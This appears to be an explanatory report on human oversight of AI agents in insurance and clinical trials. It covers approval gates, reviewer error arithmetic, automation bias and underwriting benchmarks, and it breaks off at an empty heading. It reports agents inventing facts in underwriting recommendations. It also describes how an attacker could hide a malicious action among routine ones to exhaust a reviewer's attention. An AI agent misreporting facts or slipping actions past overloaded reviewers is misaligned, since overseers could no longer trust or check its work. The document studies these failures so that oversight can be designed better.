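# Human oversight of AI agents in insurance and the life sciences

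## What these systems do and where people oversee them

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal its users give it. It plans steps, looks up information, operates other software, and may change records or trigger actions. Insurers and medicines companies have begun to give agents work that used to pass between employees. The agents read a file, query databases, assess the case, and then recommend a decision or carry it out. An agent is semi-autonomous if it carries out some steps alone but has other steps that a person must approve, can interrupt, or checks later.

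Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told US state regulators in August 2026 that when he asks companies how they govern AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He added that agents are mostly still in early pilots, according to minutes of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, or NAIC (2026). The human in the loop can be a specialist who reopens the file and works through the case again, or a clerk who clicks "approve" under a summary the agent wrote. The difference is easiest to see in two ordinary tasks.

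### A home insurance claim

A policyholder pays an insurer a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. A claim is a request for that payment. Claims handlers (adjusters, in American usage) decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay. Before the insurer issues a policy, underwriters decide whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what terms.

Allianz's Project Nemo has used agents in Australia since July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food that spoils in a power cut. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* uses the example of Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the workflow while a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks Laura's policy, a weather agent confirms that there was a storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent works out the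 amount. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a claims professional, who decides on the payment. The agents finish less than five minutes after Laura files her claim, but that figure does not include the time the professional spends on the summary.

A burst pipe needs more. An agent with wider permissions could take such a claim from the first form to the last letter, and a person could step in at every stage:

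| Step | What the agent does | What it can change | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the form, photos and invoices | The claim record | Correct the file |
| Coverage check | Compares the cause and date of the loss with the policy | A "covered" flag that steers every later step | Approve any "not covered" finding |
| Damage estimate | Prices the repair | The proposed amount | Adjust it, or send an inspector |
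| Fraud screen | Calls a model that scores the claim | Who handles the claim, and how long it waits | Investigate flagged claims; audit a sample of the rest |
| Decision | Recommends paying, part-paying or refusing | The customer's outcome, if nobody has to approve | Approve or reject |
| Payment | Instructs the bank | The insurer's money | Approve above a set amount; halt before release |
| Letter | Writes the explanation | What the customer knows about the reasons | Read before sending, or sample later |

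A wrong damage estimate does little harm until someone makes a payment based on it. The insurer no longer controls a payment or letter once it is sent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists payments and sent messages among the irreversible actions for which firms should consider human approval. Refusals deserve separate care because the customer bears the cost of a wrong one and may never contest it. On Nemo, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

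### Choosing hospitals for a clinical trial

A clinical trial tests a treatment under a protocol, the document that specifies who may take part, what happens at each visit and what the researchers measure. The company behind the trial is the sponsor, and it often hires a contract research organisation (CRO) to run it. The hospitals and clinics that enrol patients are the sites. A poor choice of sites can slow enrolment. Hulstaert, Twick and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* that slow enrolment can delay a drug's approval, leave a study too small to give a reliable answer, or end it early.

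*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic system for choosing clinical trial sites. The team comes from AstraZeneca, the contract research organization (CRO) IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. The system serves as a worked example for a validation method, and the paper doesn't report how well the sites it picked performed. An orchestrator, which directs the other components, first has a parser read the trial protocol and then turns the requirements into selection criteria. This changes nothing outside the system, but every later step relies on the criteria, so having a clinician approve them at this stage can prevent many problems. The protocol may also be unfinished. *Redefining feasibility in clinical trials* (Bruneau, Surdam and colleagues, 2024), written for a task force of sites, sponsors and CROs, reports that companies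 increasingly start assessing sites before they have settled the entry criteria. Someone would then have to rerun the agent on the final protocol.

Next, the system retrieves evidence about each site. Bruneau and colleagues group this evidence into four kinds: the site's basic profile, its equipment and laboratory capability, its past performance, and its fit with the protocol, such as how many suitable patients it sees. Past data matter because sites tend to overestimate how many patients they will recruit. The agent needs only read access for this step, and a person could interrupt if the screen shows that a source is missing or out of date.

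An agent can call a conventional statistical model to rank trial sites. Hulstaert and colleagues built one at Janssen that predicts a site's enrolment from factors including its record, patient population, specialists and ongoing trials. For inflammatory bowel disease and multiple myeloma at US sites, it outperformed the industry's usual method of relying on past enrolment. The team filled missing values with zero, so someone who saw only the ranking could not tell a hospital without specialists from one without data.

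The system in *VITAL* compares combinations of countries, but people make the final selection and approve every step of activation, the work of opening a site. Burugupalli and colleagues, who grade agents on a ten-level scale of autonomy, place it among the advisory systems. IQVIA describes its commercial service similarly. In *From AI Pilots to Real Impact* (Shankar, 2026), agents evaluate criteria and recommend sites, and experts refine and validate them. Shankar is an IQVIA vice-president and a co-author of *VITAL*, so the two accounts are not independent. An auditor could later retrace the choice from the execution record, which logs what the agent read, which tools it called, what it passed on and what people approved.

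Ranking hospitals for a clinical trial can go wrong even when almost every part of the process works. Drawing on interviews with 18 specialists, Burugupalli and colleagues describe a case in which a parser extracts the right requirements and a retrieval step finds the right enrolment history, but a hand-off then drops the site's current capacity. The resulting ranking looks sensible but could put a hospital that is already full of other trials near the top.

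### Why the two sectors belong together

An insurer's mistake can leave a family without money for a roof or medical treatment, and a list of trial sites affects which patients live near enough to join. Burugupalli and colleagues score site selection as having no plausible patient impact because the system supports an internal decision before any site opens. Yet they also require a check on which regions and populations the ranking represents, which suggests that patients are affected. Firms in both sectors must also be able to justify a decision long afterwards. Insurers answer to state examiners and courts, and trial sponsors answer to inspectors under GxP, the "good practice" rules for making, testing and monitoring medicines. GxP inspectors expect validation, meaning documented proof that a system performs acceptably for a stated use. The description of that use, called the context of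 use, covers what the system is for, who uses it, which decisions it affects and what it must not do. In both sectors, named people remain answerable, such as the claims professional who signs off a payment or the doctor who leads the trial at a site. The sectors differ mainly in volume, since a storm can bring thousands of small claims at once while a trial needs one list of sites. Claims reviewers are therefore much more likely to run short of time.

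### Scoring, writing and acting

Both workflows mix three kinds of AI, which Imsirovic defined for the NAIC regulators. Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags a case, as in the fraud screen and the enrolment forecast. Generative AI writes, summarises or extracts details from documents, and its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps, uses tools, and can update a system or move work along. A supervisor's questions depend on the kind of AI. For a predictive model, the questions are whether it is fair and whether it still performs as it did in testing. For a generative model, they are whether its output is true and whether private information stays private. For an agent, they include which systems it can reach, what it records, and whether anyone can stop or reverse what it does.

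An agent can carry all of these risks at once because it often contains or calls the older kinds of system. Suppose a fraud model trained on out-of-date claims gives an honest customer a high score. The language model that writes the file note describes the score as "strong indications of fraud". The agent then holds the payment and sends a letter asking for more documents. Each stage makes the original error look better supported. Imsirovic warned the NAIC that such an error can trigger others and move through a workflow before a person can intervene.

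The type of AI is a poor guide to the stakes. In Imsirovic's view, an agent that processes narrowly defined endorsements (changes to an existing policy) may need less control than the same kind of agent paying claims. A predictive model that sets prices is not safe just because it is familiar. IMDA distinguishes two properties that matter more, action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent with read access to a claims database can look up a claim, for example, but it needs write access to alter one. An agent's autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps. The two properties don't always go together, so an agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy but can still do serious damage if the last step is a bank transfer.

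### Where a person can step in

With a human in the loop, a person decides on each case before it takes effect. Allianz says Nemo works this way. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can step in, but cases take effect without individual approval. Checking afterwards means examining finished cases, individually or in samples. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects its next action, and a firm can put gates on some actions and not others. IMDA sets out four levels of involvement, in which a person approves every action, significant actions such as any payment, only critical actions such as payments above a set amount, or no actions, perhaps with a later audit. Imsirovic likewise told the NAIC that looking up information should not need the same approval as changing someone's coverage.

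Companies use these terms loosely. A senior Allianz manager calls "human in the loop" a core principle across all the company's AI applications. Elsewhere, Allianz explains the term as designated people who monitor a system and can intervene, which is oversight on the loop. In the same document, Allianz reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims went through fully automated processing in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. That may be a good arrangement for a routine vet's bill, but a customer who took "human in the loop" literally would expect a person to be involved in every payment. The arrangement also relies on the system to identify uncertain cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists this as an unsafe assumption about oversight in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a system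 may not hand over control even when its uncertainty is high.

Approving payments case by case can stop a bad one before it is made. Reviewing decisions afterwards is too late for that, but it can reveal patterns across cases, which Allianz looks for with dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for instance 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. If an insurer audited only refusals, it would miss the claims it had paid but should have refused.

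Gates can also be in the wrong place. Burugupalli and colleagues observe that a reviewer at the end of the process can reject an implausible recommendation but cannot detect an earlier omission that the review screen does not show. A gate too near the start gives little control over what the agent does next. For example, a study manager who approves a search plan has not approved any of the search results.

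### What the person making the final decision sees

In Laura's case, a claims professional makes the decision using the audit agent's summary of the other agents' work. If the coverage agent had read an out-of-date policy, the summary could describe the agents' findings accurately and still be wrong about the claim. The professional would catch the error only if they had the current policy and a reason to open it. Allianz does not say which documents come with the summary. Errors are even harder to catch in a ranked list of hospitals, because a trial team can question the order but cannot see which hospitals the retrieval step missed.

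Having a human make the final decision does not by itself ensure meaningful oversight. The EDPS notes that by the time a recommendation reaches a person, the system has already selected which data to treat as relevant and drawn inferences from them. If the person accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect still automated, a situation for which the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation". This reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. IMDA adds that people are especially likely to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past, so a good agent may make its reviewers less careful. Many of the EDPS's examples come from older scoring tools in policing, welfare and medicine. Agents take more steps before a person reviews their work, so there is little reason to expect the problem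 to shrink.

Effective review requires a reviewer with enough information, time and authority to change the result before harm occurs. Burugupalli and colleagues and Imsirovic both name these three conditions. The reviewer needs more information than the agent's own account because, as IMDA cautions, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. To protect the reviewer's time, the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight. Reviewers may also have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The EDPS adds that the reviewer's intentions must fit the job, a condition missing from the other two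 lists. If a pricing system is set to prioritise the insurer's margin and the reviewer does the same, the reviewer will see nothing wrong with an excessive premium.

The override rate, the share of an AI system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, may not distinguish effective review from rubber-stamping. IMDA treats a low rate, or very short response times, as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but an accurate agent would also produce a low rate. A high rate is also a concern, because the EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in production. The checklist contains a better test, which is to plant known anomalies in the reviewers' work, where this can harm nobody, and record how accurately and quickly they respond.

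## The arithmetic and arguments behind human review

Before anyone tests reviewers by planting errors in their queues, simple arithmetic can show how good a reviewer needs to be, how many cases one person can check, and why a better agent sometimes makes review less useful. The method doesn't require data about a particular insurer or drug company, but the answers depend on rates that must be measured.

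### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent handles a claim in 20 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. About one claim in three would then contain a mistake. To get 95% of claims entirely right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

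The same formula shows why small improvements are valuable. With a 98% chance of success at each step, the chance of a run without errors drops below half at 35 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99%, this happens at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

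Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline, because it assumes that every step is necessary, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. The independence assumption matters because the share of claims without mistakes depends heavily on how mistakes are spread across files. If all the mistakes fall in the same files, perhaps because 2% of the policies are illegible scans, then 98% of claims have no mistakes. If no file ever contains more than one mistake, only 60% do. Sinha and colleagues found that language models err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors. Larger models did not reduce this effect, but reasoning before answering did. Errors of this kind cluster, so for the same average reliability, more claims have no mistakes than if errors were independent, but the claims that do have mistakes contain more of them.

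Self-correction matters even more. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent cannot recover from errors, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. They chose these numbers for illustration, but they also examined 95 failed runs of real multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents that did notice a problem often changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often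 agents recover, and a language model annotated the runs without a human check. Still, it suggests that agents are less likely to correct themselves than the amount of evidence in their logs would imply.

### The lost hand-off

The formula counts steps that fail, so it can miss information lost between steps. In the trial-site case from Burugupalli and colleagues, the parser and the retrieval component would each pass a test, and the ranking misleads only because a hand-off drops the site's current capacity. Multiplying the components' reliabilities would give a high reliability figure that does not reflect this fault. If the format for passing on results has no place for current capacity, every ranking will have the same fault. Burugupalli and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not measure how common it is.

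Since the person who approves the final list cannot see the omission, it has to be caught earlier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends structured hand-offs, in which agents pass each other named fields instead of free text. In its insurance example, the agent that sorts claims passes on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. An empty field can then halt the work until someone fills it. For trial sites, this helps only if a designer has made current capacity a required field, because a fixed format cannot reveal that a field was never included.

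### When a reviewer reduces errors

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and puts right, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes d × e of the errors and creates f × (1 − e) new ones, so it reduces errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e).

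Here is the result for 1,000 claims when the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions:

| Agent's error rate | Detection rate | Errors before review | Errors put right | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

With a 5% error rate, the reviewer must catch more than 38% of the agent's errors to reduce the total. If the insurer buys a better agent that errs on only 1% of claims, the same reviewer who cut errors from 50 to 39 now raises them from 10 to 24. Even a reviewer who caught all ten would leave about 20 errors, because correct decisions far outnumber errors and the reviewer would still overturn some of them. A firm whose agent improves therefore needs reviewers who rarely overturn correct decisions, or it needs to send them only the cases where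 an error is likely.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows how much wrongful rejection can matter, although its reviewers are AI models, not people. One model produced answers, a reviewer accepted or rejected them, and the first model revised whatever the reviewer rejected. When the model reviewed its own work, it caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review did little damage mainly because the first model usually ignored the wrongful rejections. It kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that were rejected, and the three it changed all became wrong. A claims system that carries out whatever the reviewer decides would put every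 wrongful rejection into effect.

The inequality gives all errors equal weight and leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes both the cost of each error and the cost of review. Suppose an error costs L, a review costs c, and a share r of reviewed items is still wrong afterwards. Review then lowers the expected cost only when the system's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. For example, suppose a review costs AUD 5 and leaves 2% of items wrong. If an error would cost AUD 250, review is worthwhile when the system has less than a 96% chance of being right. If an error would cost AUD 10,000, the threshold is just under 98%, and it stays below 98% for any larger loss because 2% of reviewed items are still wrong. If an error would cost AUD 5, review is never worthwhile. This supports approval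 thresholds that depend on the amount at stake, which IMDA also suggests, over a single confidence score for every case.

Wang and colleagues explain that a second check helps only by catching errors the first one missed, and that checks using the same inputs tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 80% of what got past the first, 32% get past both. Two claims professionals reading the same agent-written summary may well be in the second situation.

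### How much one person can check

A reviewer with 800 cases to check in an eight-hour day can spend 36 seconds on each, even without breaks. If a careful review takes six minutes, the reviewer can give only 80 cases that much time, or one in ten.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. Once the work exceeds the limit, reviewers must skip items or check each less thoroughly, and detection falls. Suppose 40 of the 800 cases are wrong and haste cuts the detection rate from 60% to 30%. Reviewers then catch 12 errors instead of 24, and 28 get through instead of 16. A manager who watches only the number of corrections may conclude that the agent has improved.

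Naito also argues that hiring only postpones the problem if the workload grows by a steady percentage each year. At 30% annual growth, twice as many reviewers would keep up for only about 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical and concerns places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and courts. It excludes settings where an institution controls its own caseload. An insurer has partial control, since it chooses how many policies to sell and how much work to give its AI agents, but not when a storm arrives. The growth calculation may therefore not apply to claims, but the daily limit does. Naito cites one piece of evidence for that limit, a finding about patent examiners who had less time per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

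Checking a sample of cases afterwards relieves the time pressure, but it finds errors too late to stop them. If an error occurs in 1% of cases, a random sample of n cases contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability reaches 95% at 299 cases, which would take one person almost four working days to check at six minutes each. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example, and a sample of that size from the 800 cases would have about a 55% chance of including such an error. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer detects only 60% of them, a 95% chance of finding one requires 498 cases. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer would need almost 3,000 cases to have the same chance.

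Sampling therefore suits frequent faults, or faults that repeat in a known group of cases that the auditor can sample separately. It is a poor way to stop a rare and very expensive payment, for which an approval gate works better.

### Attention as a limited resource

The reviewer's detection rate has been fixed so far, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) lets it fall as the day's reviews accumulate. In this model, a guard (a program that screens an agent's proposed actions) gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. A lower threshold sends the person more of the dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones that use up attention. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, for example 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a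 floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the 45th review is 60% reliable, and by the 65th the reviewer is approving most actions.

In the simulation, the safest policy was to send the reviewer only some of the actions. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through 57%. With a capacity of 50, the best share was 72%, which let through 22% of dangerous actions instead of 39%. These failure rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult cases that the guard scored poorly. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 was enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. A storm that brings thousands of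 honest food-spoilage claims could provide the same cover for a fraudulent one.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on observations of people. In the model, a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing every action. The model also leaves out the chance that a reviewer wrongly overturns a harmless action, which would be a further reason not to send harmless cases to a person. The mechanism is useful, but the numbers don't measure how many claims a real handler can review before tiring.

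The paper also tests whether reviewers agree about what is risky. Three reviewers, all language models playing assigned characters, sorted 125 proposed actions by coding agents into safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Zero means the agreement expected by chance, given how often the reviewers used each label, and 1 means perfect agreement, so they achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these models did.

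If claims handlers disagreed to a similar extent, the review inequality would lose some of its meaning, because they would disagree about which changes were corrections and which wrongly overturned a sound decision. This hardly matters for an invoice total, which anyone can check, but it matters much more when the policy covers sudden damage and the handler has to decide whether a pipe burst or had been leaking for months.

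Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents competing for the same human attention act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. The volume grows with the number of agents. In Allianz's food-spoilage process, six agents work on a claim before the audit agent summarises it. If one person had to check each agent's work on 800 such claims in an eight-hour day, they would have six seconds for each of the 4,800 pieces of work. A summary reduces this load by leaving out most of what the reviewer might have questioned.

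According to Reid and colleagues, overloaded reviewers fall into automation bias. Repeated requests make approval a reflex, and over time people can lose the skill to do the task themselves. Reviewers can be saturated long before any error slips through, so an absence of incidents is weak evidence that review is working. Reid and colleagues propose that firms set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff when the load exceeds it. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch when they have enough time with what they catch at normal speed. Their framework draws on existing research and conversations with industry, and it does not measure how common saturation is. Logs of real reviewers give some evidence of falling scrutiny.

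### Green's case against requiring oversight

If a reviewer can be overloaded or do net harm, a rule that demands one may be worse than useless. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Its steps are as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.
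2. This condition protects people only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones and change the bad ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and neither training nor explanations of the output have solved the problem.
4. Officials and the public nevertheless regard the overseer as a safeguard, so they accept systems that they might otherwise have rejected.
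5. When a system causes harm, the blame falls on the person who approved its output, and the people who built and bought it escape.

Green concludes that rules requiring human review reduce scrutiny of a system without reliably reducing its harm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of rearrest when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but allowed its use because judges were free to disagree with it. Green argues that these doubts should have led the court to question the score itself. Human review can also shift blame away from the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

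Green's argument depends mainly on the empirical claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. In the terms used above, Green claims that d is usually too low and f too high. The evidence comes largely from risk scores and similar tools that predate today's agents, and not all of it supports the claim. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim about blame rests on cases, which show that it happens but not how often.

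Green writes about government but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere because many of the policies do too. It transfers fairly easily to insurance. A claims handler who has 36 seconds per case, and whose name goes on the refusal, is responsible for a result that someone else determined by setting the workload. Green also argues that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because opponents could no longer point to its errors. An insurer could accurately review every output of a pricing model and still have no good answer to whether it should use that model.

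### Designing and testing the reviewer's job

One reply is that Green's evidence shows the failures of badly designed oversight, and that firms can design it better. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, a person clicking "approve" is not effective oversight unless harm falls. They accept much of Green's case, including that overseers can introduce errors and that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they attribute these problems to faults in staffing, tools and working time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research results mixed and gives a favourable example: on certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from a set of options that the system proposed.

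A firm can test whether its own oversight design works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two methods. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training and that there is a stop button. In the second, reviewers oversee the system for a set period, and the experiment records whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a process can pass it even if reviewers catch nothing. The experiment tests whether oversight works, but it needs specialist staff, its results may not carry over to another setting, and it may need repeating when the system or the team changes.

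*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that build and test software, suggests measures for such a test, including the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, the time they take compared with the time available, and their override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing its work, but an override rate that matches the error rate does not prove that someone is. If an agent errs on 5% of claims, a person who rejected one claim in 20 at random would match that rate and raise the errors in 1,000 claims from 50 to 95. Planted errors would expose this reviewer. A sound test also needs cases known to be correct, because planted errors alone measure d but not f.

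The sample doesn't have to be huge to be informative. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is well above the 38% needed in the earlier example, provided f is 2%.

Green would accept most of this. Green asks agencies to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm before they adopt it, and to keep monitoring afterwards. The remaining disagreement is about the default, because Green would presume that oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise, and would have the public or an elected body approve the evidence. Langer and colleagues worry that such testing could place an undue burden on the organisations that provide and use AI systems. For high-value claims and refusals, Green's default seems better, since the arithmetic shows that an untested reviewer may be making things worse.

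### Somebody to appeal to

The other reply is that a person does more than catch errors. Someone whose claim has been rejected may want to explain a circumstance missing from the file and get an answer from somebody who can change the result. If firms removed people altogether, the customer would have nobody to appeal to. Green says the answer is "certainly not" simply to remove human oversight. Green also warns that automated decisions threaten due process because people often get no notice of them and no real chance to challenge them. Twelve of the laws Green surveyed give people a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision.

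The arithmetic favours review on appeal. People who contest a refusal are more likely than average to have a good case, so the error rate among contested decisions should be well above the rate for all claims. If 30% of contested refusals were wrong, a reviewer who wrongly overturned 2% of the correct ones would need to catch only about 5% of the errors to do more good than harm. Reviewers would also have far fewer cases, and so more time for each.

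But an appeal helps only those who make one. Green objects that this right puts the burden on people after the harm is done, that many lack the means or knowledge to use it, and that a remedy can be slow. Many customers might reasonably decide that appealing a refused claim of AUD 250 is not worth the trouble.

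## Tests of AI agents on insurance and drug development work

The arithmetic above uses error rates invented for illustration. Since 2025, researchers have measured some actual error rates on insurance and life sciences tasks. They usually compare a system's answers with reference answers, so the meaning of a score depends on where the reference answers came from.

### Commercial underwriting with a critic

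Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested an agent that helps underwrite business insurance. It reads an application and its supporting documents, looks up the insurer's guidelines, and recommends that the insurer bind the policy (commit to it), decline it or refer it. The same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then acts as a sceptical critic, checking each stated fact against the documents and listing problems. The agent revises its draft once, and an underwriter makes the final decision. The agent can only read data, and its output form has no field that could put a policy into force.

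On 500 cases, the critic raised the share of correct recommendations from 92% to 96%. The share of cases with invented content, such as a monitored alarm that appeared in none of the documents, fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. The agent would have wrongly bound 18 policies alone and five with the critic. The share of correct recommendations rose most on complex cases, from 85% to 93%, compared with 98% to 99% on simple ones. One restaurant stated in its application that it served no liquor, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone recommended standard terms, and the critic detected the bar.

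The critic caught 87% of real problems, and the agent fixed 91% of what the critic flagged, so roughly one problem in five remained. One of these involved a daycare centre on the premises, which should have triggered a special rule. Neither the agent nor the critic fully recognised it. They run on the same model and read the same file, so they are likely to miss some of the same problems.

An underwriter who wrongly overturns 2% of sound recommendations, as in the earlier example, would have to catch more than 23% of the agent's errors to reduce the total number of errors when the agent works without the critic, and more than 48% when it works with the critic. The accuracy figures cover recommendations before an underwriter acts on them, so they don't measure how many errors underwriters catch.

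It is also unclear what "correct" meant. Roy and Singh describe the reference decisions as a consensus of experienced underwriters, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements. Their cases came from Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI. Their description is hard to reconcile with *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Snorkel AI built its underwriting test. A language model wrote profiles of fictional companies, underwriters checked that the tasks were realistic, and the reference answers came from a fictional insurer's rules. The six task types include finding a firm's industry code and suggesting a deductible, but not deciding whether to bind a policy. Roy and Singh also list 100% accuracy for human underwriters. Because the human decisions were the reference, that figure is true by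 definition and is not evidence that people outperform the agent.

### Small businesses and missing facts

In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested systems that accept or reject insurance applications on their own or refer them to a person. A language model wrote a 143-page guidebook covering 127 types of small business. The team created five applications for each type, 635 in all, and human reviewers checked that the facts, decisions and reasons were consistent.

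The simplest system gave a language model the application and some guidebook text in a single prompt. Another first searched the guidebook for relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The agentic workflow could also work out which fact was missing, look for it in simulated outside data, combine facts, and refer the case if the answer wasn't there. These are the shares of correct decisions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

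| Application | Single prompt | With retrieval | Agentic workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that is unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

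The agentic workflow helped most when the deciding fact was unavailable and the right response was to stop. In those cases, the single prompt got about 55 of 127 applications wrong and the agentic workflow about 20. Even the best system therefore failed to refer these applications about one time in six, which matters for any firm that relies on an agent to refer its own difficult cases. The workflow also mattered more than the model. The agentic workflow scored 85.1% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, well above GPT-5.2 with a single prompt. Some of that gain may come from outside data, which only the agentic workflow could look up.

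On the 127 applications that openly broke a rule, the simpler systems did slightly better than the agentic workflow, scoring 84.3% against 81.9%, a difference of only three applications. One example of such a breach is a café that reports earning 60% of its revenue from wine and beer when the guidebook allows no alcohol sales. Once it had the revenue figure, a conventional rule engine, which applies fixed conditions, could enforce that limit exactly. Richardson and colleagues make this point but did not test a rule engine, so their results don't show how many applications simple rules would have settled. The agentic workflow got 23 of these applications wrong, which is a good argument for adding a rule engine.

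*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for checking clinical trial reports. Language models help interpret the documents but do not determine whether the reported numbers are correct.

### Reports of side effects

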